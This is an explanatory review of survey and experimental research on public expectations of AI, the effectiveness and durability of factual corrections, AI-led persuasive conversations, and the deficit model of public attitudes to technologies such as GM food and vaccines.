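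In August 2026, Anthropic had the pollster Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults, and put most of the same questions to 1,334 of its own employees. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were to judge what is technically possible, whether or not any company would use it. According to Park's detailed Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups gave similar answers about the present.

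*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff but 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

Ordinary Americans mostly agreed with people who build current systems and use them every day, which is the best evidence here that the public doesn't grossly underestimate those systems. The evidence is limited, though, because employees' opinions are not test results, and the two groups could agree because both are wrong in the same direction. Morning Consult also drew its sample from an online panel that people sign up for, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet, and they may know the least about chatbots. Between 12% and 21% of the public, depending on the question, said they didn't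 know. The analysts dropped those answers, so the 39% is a share of people with an opinion. Counting everyone, it would be between 31% and 34%.

Anthropic sells language models, and its value depends on what they will do next, so a finding that insiders expect far more from AI than outsiders do is good publicity for the company. Its employees also chose to work there, which people who expect little from AI are less likely to do. These are reasons not to treat the employees' forecasts as correct and the public's as errors, though they don't make the figures false. A forecast for 2030 is a misperception only if the person still holds it after events have contradicted it.

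Sacher and colleagues found differences in people's experience of AI that may explain part of the gap. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may be describing their own work accurately, since AI can speed up some jobs much more than others. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

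The public's expectations also changed. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, and according to Park, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. That is a fast change for about a month, and it happened without anyone setting out to correct these people. The survey can't show what caused it.

### Dislike that assumes ability

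People who give AI low ratings in polls are often judging its effects. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an index that Axios and the polling company CivicScience built from six statements about AI, using responses from more than 7,300 US adults surveyed in October 2026. Overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, more negative than positive. Respondents expected AI to make the economy grow, but they didn't expect that growth to bring jobs.

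In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. Nearly half put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. The fear of job losses is evidence against assuming that respondents have a low opinion of AI's abilities, since people have less reason to fear losing work to a machine that can't do it. It doesn't prove that they have a high opinion, because they may fear that employers will replace people with something worse.

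Some questions are worded in a way that presupposes AI's abilities. Rainie and Anderson had people choose between two statements, and 64% agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks", while 36% preferred the view that freedom from routine tasks would let people find greater purpose. Someone who thinks AI can't do most tasks, and won't be able to, had no suitable option. British opinion seems warmer. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that people there who expect language models to do more good than harm outnumber those who expect the opposite, and that men are consistently more positive than women. These results also measure attitudes, since a man and a woman could agree on what a model can do but differ on whether they welcome it.

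### How a survey could show underestimation

The claim that the public underestimates language models is mostly an assumption. The Searchlight poll shows that many people are wrong about how language models work, and the sentiment surveys show dislike. The creativity figures reflect both what people think the models can do and how they define "creativity". Anthropic's comparison uses employees' opinions as its standard. None of these surveys compares people's estimates with a model's measured score on the same task.

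Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 compared the share of tasks that workers say AI can do for them now with observed use in their occupations and a theoretical estimate of what AI could do (Anthropic, 2026). The workers' reports were consistently higher than observed use and lower than the theoretical estimate. The theoretical estimate is an upper bound, and nobody measured it by having a model do the work, so reports below it don't show that workers underestimate AI. Reports could also exceed observed use without workers overestimating AI, because not everyone in an occupation does every task and the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than average. The share workers reported also varied with national income, by about ten percentage points, and was lower in richer countries.

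A proper test would name a model and a date, show people a sample of tasks, and ask how often the model would succeed at each. The researchers would then run the model on the same tasks and work out, for each one,

error = estimated success rate − measured success rate

A negative number means underestimation and a positive one means overestimation. The date matters because the measured rate can change quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. The researchers would also have to report the tasks separately. Suppose our librarian expects ChatGPT to give a genuine reference 95% of the time and to solve a new puzzle 30% of the time, but the true rates are 70% and 55%. The errors are +25 and −25 points, which average to zero, so the librarian would look perfectly informed despite being badly wrong about both tasks.

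If the database picture shapes what people expect, those who hold it should show this pattern more strongly than those who chose word prediction: too much confidence when an answer might be stored and too little when it couldn't be. If the two groups made the same estimates, the 45% figure would matter much less than it seems to, because their mistake about the mechanism would not affect what they expect a chatbot to get right.

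## Experiments on whether corrections change factual beliefs

Experimenters measure the effect of a correction by deciding at random who sees it. Surveys can't isolate this effect, because people who have heard a correction differ in many other ways from people who haven't. In the standard design, two groups see a false claim, one of them also sees a correction, and both then rate how far they believe the claim. A third group that sees neither provides a baseline. Some researchers also question the same people again days or weeks later. Most of these experiments deal with politics, health or invented news stories, so they apply to beliefs about language models only by analogy.

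Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used invented news reports. One said FC Tokyo had left its winger Yasuto Tanaka out of an important match. It came in four versions: with a claim that Tanaka had failed a drug test, with the team chairman's denial of this, with both, or with neither. The researchers then asked participants questions that didn't mention drugs, such as how the club could avoid such a situation in future, and counted the answers that assumed Tanaka had taken drugs.

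Across four stories of this kind, 276 American adults relied less on the false claim when they had also read the denial. But they still relied on it more than when they had read only the denial, an effect called continued influence.

Psychologists have two main explanations for it. One is that people want a complete account of why something happened, and a bare denial removes the cause without supplying another. The other is that people store both the claim and the correction in memory, but the familiar claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort. If the first explanation is right, a correction should offer another cause, such as a knee injury. The first explanation also fits Peters's newcomer, who can't account for the conversation after a bare denial.

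### The backfire effect

In 2005 and 2006, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim about subjects such as the Iraq war or stem cell research, and some versions included a passage debunking the claim. In two of the five experiments, the passage increased belief in the claim among the students already most inclined to believe it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect when they published the results in 2010.

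They concluded that corrections may fail and can sometimes make things worse. Two results out of five, both in subgroups of students at one university, could not show that corrections usually make things worse, but many people took the conclusion to mean that. ABC News summarised the research as showing that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues and found no backfire on any of them. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, notes that on about 80% of those issues, how much the corrections changed people's beliefs depended on their ideology. People accepted welcome corrections more readily than unwelcome ones, but the unwelcome ones didn't make their beliefs less accurate. Porter and Wood later extended the count to 63 issues. Corrections significantly improved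 accuracy on more than 96% of them, and again none backfired.

In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan, who had helped discover the backfire effect, concluded that it is extremely rare in practice and that corrections typically make people's beliefs modestly more accurate. His change of mind carries some weight because his reputation was tied to the effect.

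A correction might also backfire by making a false claim more familiar. To deny a claim, a speaker usually has to repeat it, and familiarity can make a claim seem true. The risk should be greatest when the audience has never heard the claim before. Prike and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. A denial on its own did not increase reliance on the false claim, either immediately or a week later.

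For the third experiment, the researchers chose stories in which readers had reason to distrust the denial, and they found mixed evidence of backfire. A reader may take a football club's denial of a drugs story as a sign that there is some truth to it. An AI company that says its chatbot has no feelings might run the same risk, though these experiments did not test that. Apart from such cases, backfire can't explain why misconceptions last.

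### A meta-analysis that seemed to show that corrections fail

In June 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin of the University of Pennsylvania published a meta-analysis that combined the results of many experiments to estimate how well corrections to misinformation about science work overall. It covered 74 experiments with 60,000 participants, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*. Chan and Albarracin wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk such misinformation "were, on average, not successful".

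Given how the authors defined success, this result does not show that corrections leave beliefs unchanged. If it did, it would be the best available evidence for the view that facts don't change minds.

Researchers use effect sizes to compare studies with different scales. The usual measure, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a correction that lowers average belief by 10 points has an effect of d = 0.4.

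An experimenter can measure a correction against either of two starting points:

correction effect = belief after the false claim − belief after the correction

persistence effect = belief after the correction − belief before the false claim

Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 2 out of 10 before they hear it, 6 after they hear it and 4 after a correction. The correction has undone half of the increase. A laboratory that compares the 6 with the 4 records a gain of 2, while one that compares the 4 with the 2 records a shortfall of 2. Chan and Albarracin gave the shortfalls a minus sign and combined them with the gains, so the mean in this example would be zero.

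The combined score also gives odd results in other cases. In the table, the first two ratings stay at 2 and 6, and the belief that remains after the correction varies.

| Belief after correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Combined score | What the correction did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +2 | Undid all the damage |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Undid half of it |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Undid a quarter of it |
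| 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 | Nothing |
| 7 | −1 | 5 | −3 | Backfired |

If b is belief before the claim, m is belief after it and c is belief after the correction, then

combined score = ½[(m − c) − (c − b)] = (b + m)/2 − c

The score is therefore zero when a correction undoes half of the false claim's effect on belief, and negative when it undoes less than half or none of it. An average close to zero means that corrections undid about half of the effect, which most people would call a partial success.

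Two critiques made this point. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared the calculation to judging a diet. If someone wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, blamed the null result on pooling two distinct types of effect.

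Simmons then separated the two effects in the authors' own data. The correction effect was 0.48 and the persistence effect was 0.39, both far from zero. The combined figure was slightly positive mainly because the dataset held more correction effects than persistence effects. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 0.05. With twice as many persistence effects as correction effects, it would have been about −0.1, even if people responded to corrections in the same way.

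### The authors' reply

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never claimed that corrections have no effect. By "debunking" they meant removing a misconception completely, so a correction that left half of it in place did not count as a success. They combined the correction effect and the persistence effect partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both, while 45% reported only the correction effect and 27% only the persistence effect. Choosing one would have meant discarding much of the evidence. Combining them also suited their preregistered aim, which was to find out which conditions make corrections work better or worse, not to estimate an average.

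That last defence is a good one, because the combined score can rank corrections even though its zero point is misleading. If a detailed correction lowers belief further than a brief one, it raises the correction effect and shrinks the shortfall, and either change raises the score. The ranking could still be wrong if, for example, studies of detailed corrections measured the correction effect more often than other studies did. With that caution, the disputed average doesn't affect the finding that corrections work better when they are detailed and worse when the topic divides people politically.

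Chan and Albarracin's best statistical argument concerns unpublished studies. When they plotted the correction effects against the precision of each study, weak or negative effects seemed to be missing, and researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that fail. Among the persistence effects, the missing results seemed to be cases in which the belief gave way, perhaps because researchers who study stubborn beliefs didn't publish them. The combined results looked more balanced, so the two exaggerations may well cancel, at least in part. But the combined results give a better estimate of whether corrections undo more than half of the damage, which is a different question from whether corrections work.

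Other parts of Chan and Albarracin's reply to Simmons are weaker. They objected that they had integrated the effects with established multivariate methods, not "averaged" them, but Simmons had already pointed out that a simple average gives almost the same number. They also described a negative combined score as a sign of backfiring, but as the table shows, a correction can lower belief from 6 to 5 and still get a negative score.

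The two sides also disagreed about how other researchers had read the meta-analysis. Butler and colleagues looked at 52 papers that cited it and judged that 35% had used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing for scientific misinformation. Chan and Albarracin reviewed the same papers and accepted only six, or 12%. They excluded many of the others, saying those papers referred to the debunking effect and not the correction effect. One of the excluded works, by Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, said that debunking was on average "unsuccessful in reducing misperceptions". The correction effect reported in the meta-analysis contradicts that statement. If specialists in misinformation misread the technical sense of "debunking", the wording of the abstract is at least partly responsible.

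### Which effect size stands

The meta-analysis originally reported an overall result of 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.43. The authors later found mistakes in how they had coded some of the effect sizes and corrected the result to 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Papers that cite the meta-analysis may give either figure.

The correction effect, rather than either of these figures, addresses whether corrections reduce false beliefs. Chan and Albarracin put it at 0.39 in the corrected data, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. (Simmons's 0.48 comes from the same data under a different statistical model.) They put the persistence effect at 0.34. These estimates suggest that corrections undid slightly more than half of the misinformation's effect on beliefs, since 0.39 is 53% of 0.39 + 0.34. The calculation is rough because the two numbers come from different studies, and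 0.39 is too high if researchers left failed corrections unpublished. Simmons would use none of these averages, because the studies differ so much that their mean describes no particular correction.

Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but found that the null result was fragile, because the effect became statistically significant when they used other methods of meta-analysis. One of their analyses gave a Bayes factor of about 1.4. This means that the data were 1.4 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none, which is hardly evidence either way.

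Chan and Albarracin are right that 0.39 is a small effect compared with the 1.14 to 1.33 that Chan's earlier meta-analysis found for corrections in general. They are also right that a small change in belief may not be enough to alter attitudes or behaviour. But their data do not support the claim that facts have no effect on false beliefs about science.

### How long a correction lasts

In Prike and colleagues' second experiment, some of the 604 participants answered questions right after reading the stories and others a week later. Among people who had read the false claim, the correction reduced reliance on it by d = 0.89 immediately and by d = 0.39 after a week, less than half as much.

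Part of that loss is ordinary forgetting. On a memory test about unrelated details of the stories, participants averaged 9.6 out of 12 when tested immediately and 5.5 when tested a week later. People have little reason to remember the details of an invented news story, so real claims might be a fairer test.

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people, run in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. The experiments used false claims that were circulating at the time and PolitiFact's published fact-checks of them. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing the fact-check lowered it by 10.5. None of the fact-checks backfired, and people who saw both the claim and the fact-check ended up about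 six points more accurate than people who saw neither.

The researchers questioned the participants again at least a week later and found that 66% of the effect remained. In the two experiments with a third round of questions, 50% remained after more than two weeks. If the initial effect was about six points, roughly four points remained after a week and three after two weeks. Coppock and colleagues also cite two international studies by Porter and Wood, one of them with Yamil Velez, in which 40% and 39% of the effect remained after two weeks.

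In one study, fact-checks of false COVID-19 claims, such as that hydroxychloroquine cures the disease, reduced the claims' perceived accuracy by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. By the next round of questions, the researchers could no longer detect an effect in either country, and showing people the same fact-checks again didn't make the effect last.

This result and those of the other studies would all fit reasonably well with a pattern in which half of a correction's effect is left after two weeks and little or nothing after two months. The rounds of this study were about a month apart in the United States and two months apart in Britain, so the effect had longer to fade than in the other studies. The results were also too imprecise to rule out that up to about a quarter of the American effect and a third of the British one survived.

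Outside the laboratory, people also keep hearing the false claim after it has been corrected. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama, who released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011 to answer the rumour that he had been born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. It is hard to imagine a more definitive correction, but politicians and commentators could keep repeating the rumour after the certificate was released.

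Most people who need a correction never see it. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a debunked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Experimenters, by contrast, show the correction to everyone in the treatment group. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that even Donald Trump's supporters changed their views about claims of fraud in the 2020 election when the researchers showed them fact-checks. The belief that fraud was widespread persisted anyway. A misconception can therefore be common even if almost everyone who holds it would change their view somewhat after reading a correction.

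Attention matters even among people who see a correction. In Coppock and colleagues' data, the kinds of people who spent longest reading the fact-checks were also the ones whose beliefs improved most. The fact-checks were full of evidence and argument, unlike the short, simple false claims. The details that make a correction convincing may also put off some of its intended readers.

### When belief changes and opinion doesn't

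During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan and colleagues tested whether fact-checking Trump would change what people thought of him. Trump had said in his convention speech that crime was rising. Some participants read a news article about the speech. Others read the same article with government statistics showing that violent crime had fallen dramatically since the early 1990s. Two other versions added, after the statistics, real statements by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, questioning the figures and suggesting that the FBI should not be trusted. A control group read about birdwatching.

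The statistics made beliefs about crime more accurate, including among Trump's supporters, even when Manafort's attack came straight afterwards. In a second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, a fact-check about unemployment in Michigan and Ohio had a similar effect. Neither experiment measurably changed attitudes towards Trump.

Coppock and colleagues found the same result four years later with many more claims. They asked participants to rate the politicians and groups each claim was about on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The fact-checks that had moved beliefs by 10.5 points moved these ratings by less than half a point.

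Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. In a series of survey experiments published in 2019, Daniel Hopkins and colleagues gave people the correct figure. Participants lowered their estimates, but their views on immigration hardly changed.

One explanation is that people accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their existing opinion. A Trump supporter who learns that crime has fallen can credit tougher policing and longer sentences. Nyhan's review describes several studies in which people updated their beliefs and then assigned blame or credit along party lines.

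People can keep an opinion after giving up a belief that went with it without being biased. A voter may support a candidate for twenty reasons that don't include the crime rate in 1991. Someone who wants less immigration because of its effect on wages has no obvious reason to change their mind when they learn that immigrants make up a smaller share of the population than they thought. People may also have adopted the false belief because it suited their opinion, in which case correcting the belief leaves the opinion in place because the opinion never depended on it.

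If that is right, attitudes should change when the corrected fact is close to the reason for the attitude. There is some evidence that they do. Nyhan cites experiments that increased both belief in climate change and support for action on it, and Coppock and colleagues mention an experiment in which viewers rated a candidate's debate performance more highly after a fact-check confirmed that the candidate had told the truth. Correcting a belief about language models should likewise change someone's attitude to them only if the attitude was based on that belief. Someone who dislikes chatbots because they threaten jobs has no reason to like them more after learning that they don't look up answers in a database.

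### Conversations with an AI

The best evidence that facts can change minds comes from an experiment with a language model. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues published a study of more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it in their own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against what they had written over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

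Conspiracy theories are supposed to be the hardest beliefs to shift, and this effect lasted two months, much longer than most corrections have lasted in other experiments. Still, the average participant kept four-fifths of their belief after the conversation. The result shows that evidence can durably weaken a cherished belief, but one good conversation usually doesn't get rid of it.

Later work has extended the method to other subjects. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, cite a 2025 study in which language models brought people closer to the scientific consensus on climate change. Their own experiment, in December 2025 and January 2026, was about economics. They looked for Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget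 works like a household's. Of the initial pool, 93% held at least one. Each of the 2,144 final participants then had three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

Among participants who received no warning about the chatbot, agreement with the false belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% gave up the belief completely or switched to the economists' side.

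These numbers probably overstate the conversation's effect. Everyone in the experiment talked to ChatGPT, so there was no group to show how answers would have changed without it. DiGiuseppe and Robison had also selected people who agreed with the false statement at least moderately, and some people who give a high answer once will give a lower one the next time by chance. Others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly. The second measurement came straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether any change lasted. "False" here means contrary to what most orthodox economists think, which is a looser standard than a fact-check of a crime statistic.

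The evidence is much firmer on the effect of what participants read beforehand, because this was assigned at random. Some saw a message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This version reduced the change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86, and cut the share who reversed their view from 34% to 22%. The transcripts suggest this may be because participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, rather than disengaging.

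Trust in the source accounts for some of the effect, but most of it survived a direct attack on the chatbot's neutrality. The rest presumably comes from things that a short correction can't provide. Fact-checkers have to guess why their readers believe a claim. In these experiments the model had the participant's answer to work from, and in Costello and colleagues' experiment it also had the participant's reasons. The model could also answer participants' objections, whereas a reader who objects to an article gets no reply. Having to reply also holds people's attention, which Coppock and colleagues found ordinary fact-checks fail to do. Three rounds also leave room for detail and a replacement explanation, both of which the work on meta-analysis and continued influence suggests including.

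DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that personal tailoring, the quality of the arguments and the quantity of information may explain the success, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes. If it is mostly quantity, the success is less reassuring, because a model can produce large amounts of plausible detail for a false conclusion as easily as for a true one. DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite experiments in which language models promoted conspiracy beliefs instead of reducing them. Since these conversations can move people in either direction, they are a powerful way to correct a belief only if whoever sets them up has the facts right.

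A chatbot used to correct misconceptions about language models would be arguing about itself. A user who suspects that the developer trained it to deny having feelings has a better reason to distrust it than one who has seen a photograph of Altman with a politician. The economics experiment suggests that such suspicion would weaken the correction without cancelling it, but it tested political bias rather than self-interest.

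These conversations also don't solve the problem of reaching people, because the researchers recruited the participants, chose the topic and started the discussion. In everyday life, people would have to choose to let a chatbot challenge their beliefs, and participants who had read the strong warning were less willing to do that again.

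## Studies of genetically modified food, vaccines, nuclear power and nanotechnology

The deficit model is the view that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge about it, and will accept it once they are informed. A company that hopes to calm its critics by explaining how its chatbot works relies on this idea. Nobody has had time to test it properly on language models, but researchers have spent decades testing it on older technologies.

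If the deficit model is right, people who know more science should approve of technology more, and people who learn more should become more approving.

### How closely knowledge and approval go together

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, covering about 15 years from 1989. Each survey included a short quiz, with items such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and questions about attitudes to science in general or to particular technologies. The researchers measured how strongly quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education.

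On average, people whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher had attitudes 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is a difference of 1.6 points. Knowledge explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes (0.08 squared is 0.0064) beyond what age, sex and education explained. For attitudes to science in general, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations and the share explained was at most about 2%.

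The link between knowledge and attitudes is small but probably real. When Allum and colleagues added 200 invented results of zero to their data, to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average correlation fell only to 0.05 and was still statistically significant. The quizzes also had only four to ten items, and such crude measurement makes a link look weaker than it is. If only 60% of the variation in each scale reflected real differences between people, the true correlation for science in general would be about 0.23. Knowledge would still explain only about 5% of the variation in attitudes.

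The strength of the link depends on the technology and the quiz's subject. The figures below are sums of coefficients from Allum and colleagues' statistical model.

| Attitude to | General science knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
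| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The deficit model does about as well for nuclear power as for science in general. The figure of 0.22 for genetic medicine is too imprecise to count as a real difference. The model does badly for genetically modified (GM) food, where general knowledge made almost no difference to attitudes. Knowing some genetics mattered more. Allum and colleagues say it restores the link between knowledge and attitudes to about the level for science in general, but by their own coefficients it restores the link to about half that level.

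The result has held up on a much larger scale. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed a 2018 survey of 149,000 people in 144 countries. They found a figure of 0.16 for attitudes to science in general, and the link between knowledge and attitudes was positive in every country except Morocco. Their measure of knowledge was weak, as they acknowledge. It had three items, including one that asked whether respondents had ever heard of a vaccine and another that asked how well they had understood a definition of science the interviewer had just read out.

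Neither study shows that knowledge causes approval. People who already like science may pay more attention to it, or another trait may lead people both to learn about science and to like it.

### Nanotechnology and the effect of values

A third characteristic does seem to explain the link between knowledge and support for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 2000s, few Americans said they knew much about it, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that the public would come to support it as people learned more.

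For *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues studied about 1,850 people, giving some of them balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits and giving the others none. They also measured participants' values, including whether individuals should look after themselves or the community should look after them, and whether society should be hierarchical or equal.

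The information did not make people more favourable overall, but it drove two groups apart. Compared with participants who had read nothing, individualists who favoured hierarchy were more inclined to think the benefits outweighed the risks, and egalitarians who favoured community were less inclined to think so. The researchers also found that people who were already familiar with nanotechnology tended to be individualists who favoured hierarchy. Their values, rather than their knowledge, seemed to explain their enthusiasm. Values may also explain part of the link that Allum and colleagues found, since they could adjust for age, sex and education but not for values.

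Kahan calls the underlying process cultural cognition. According to *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a paper on the same theory, people accept or dismiss evidence of risk depending on whether it fits their idea of how society should be organised. Someone who values free enterprise has a motive to doubt that a technology is dangerous, because widespread belief in the danger would justify restricting industry.

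The nanotechnology result doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because a balanced text lists both risks and benefits, and two careful readers who care about different things can reach different verdicts. It also doesn't mean that a public dispute will follow. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach et al., 2019) discusses a later analysis of a large American social survey, in which nanotechnology and GM food were the only issues that had not become politically polarised. On both, the people furthest from the scientific consensus knew less science, whatever their politics. This doesn't contradict Kahan's experiment, because values are not the same as party. But an experimenter who shows people a list of risks and asks for a verdict can produce a division that never becomes important outside the laboratory.

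Sturgis and colleagues consider it well established that values and ideology change how knowledge affects attitudes. On some contested subjects, people who know more tend to have more favourable attitudes in the population as a whole, but not among conservatives or religious people.

### Opponents who say the benefits would not matter

Information about risks and benefits should have no effect on people who object to a technology on principle. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, tried to find out how many such people there are. In the summer of 2013 they asked US adults whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

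Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71% (46% of the whole sample) also agreed with the statement about prohibition, and the researchers classed them as absolutists. When they imagined someone eating GM food, absolutists reported an average disgust of 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 among other opponents and 2.6 among supporters. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents will not respond to arguments about risks and benefits.

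Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed that absolutists ignore consequences. Perceived risk was the best predictor of absolutists' support for restricting GM food, accounting for about 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. This relationship was, if anything, stronger among absolutists than among other opponents.

Gray and Schein also think the question about prohibition is misleading. They ask whether child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but because of the harm to children, and partly because they can't imagine the benefits. Similarly, someone convinced that GM food causes cancer may agree that it should be banned regardless, without seriously considering a world in which it is harmless.

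This is a good objection to taking the answers literally, but it doesn't show that perceived harm drives the opposition, because people who object to GM food on principle may come to believe it is dangerous as a result. Scott and colleagues make this point, and they rejected the reanalysis in a reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. When Fernbach and colleagues asked people for their main reason for worrying about GM food, 73% chose food safety or health, and extreme opponents were more likely to choose it than moderates were. Few people seem to see their own objection as one that facts about safety couldn't change.

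Later surveys have confirmed that opponents of genetically modified food give absolutist answers. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports a survey of 1,599 people in three countries, in which 81% of American opponents, 87% of German ones and 93% of French ones said that consequences wouldn't matter. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), a representative German study, found that opponents were more absolutist than supporters and were willing to donate more to keep the technology out than supporters were to promote it.

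Repeating the question can't show whether people mean what they say, however. That would take an experiment in which absolutists see strong evidence of safety or benefit and then answer again. The researchers who proposed the idea of absolute opposition reported in a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), that opposition responded specifically to arguments that countered the moral objection, which suggests that it can shift. If so, many absolutists have been hearing arguments that don't address their objection, rather than being closed to argument.

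### Opponents who know little and feel sure

Fernbach and colleagues gave 501 Americans a quiz of 15 true-or-false questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Participants also rated how well they understood GM food and how strongly they opposed it. The most extreme opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest.

Opponents and supporters overlapped a lot in what they knew, and many extreme opponents must have known more than the average supporter. Each extra point of opposition on a seven-point scale went with a score 1.35 points lower on a quiz marked from −45 to 45, so the most extreme opponents scored, on average, about eight points below people with no opposition. Opposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in quiz scores and about 9% in self-rated understanding.

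The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for education, and when they asked about understanding before opposition, so that participants were not justifying a strong opinion they had just stated. It also appeared for gene therapy. In new samples from France and Germany, extreme opponents again rated their understanding more highly, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance. Older European data support the original finding, with stronger opposition significantly linked to less knowledge in 20 of 25 countries. The pattern did not appear for climate change, perhaps because people's opinions on it follow their political side and depend less on their own knowledge.

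This study partly supports the deficit model, although people often cite it as evidence against the model. The strongest opponents knew the least, so a lesson in genetics would be aimed at the right people. But people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to sit through the lesson. Fernbach and colleagues suggest getting them to see the gaps in their knowledge first. This is plausible, since earlier research found that people lower their estimate of their own understanding when they try to explain how something works. However, the surveys measured knowledge and opposition at a single moment, so they can't show that teaching people genetics or making them aware of what they don't know would reduce opposition.

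### Correcting a myth about the flu vaccine

In 2012, about four in ten Americans believed that a flu vaccine can give you the flu. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, tested a correction adapted from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. They randomly assigned 1,000 adults to read the correction, read about the dangers of flu, or read nothing, as a control group. All participants had already said how much they worried about vaccine side effects.

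The correction reduced belief in the myth. Among the quarter of the sample who worried most, the share who accepted the myth fell from 70% to 51%, and among everyone else it fell from 39% to 27%. But the correction didn't make the less worried any more likely to say they would get vaccinated, and among the most worried, the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated fell from 46% to 27%. The warning about the dangers of flu had no significant effect on beliefs or intentions.

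Nyhan and Reifler suggest that worried people defended their attitude by thinking of other reasons to avoid the vaccine, but they did not observe this. An earlier study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had found the same combination of effects. Parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines became less likely to believe that the vaccine causes autism, but also less willing to vaccinate.

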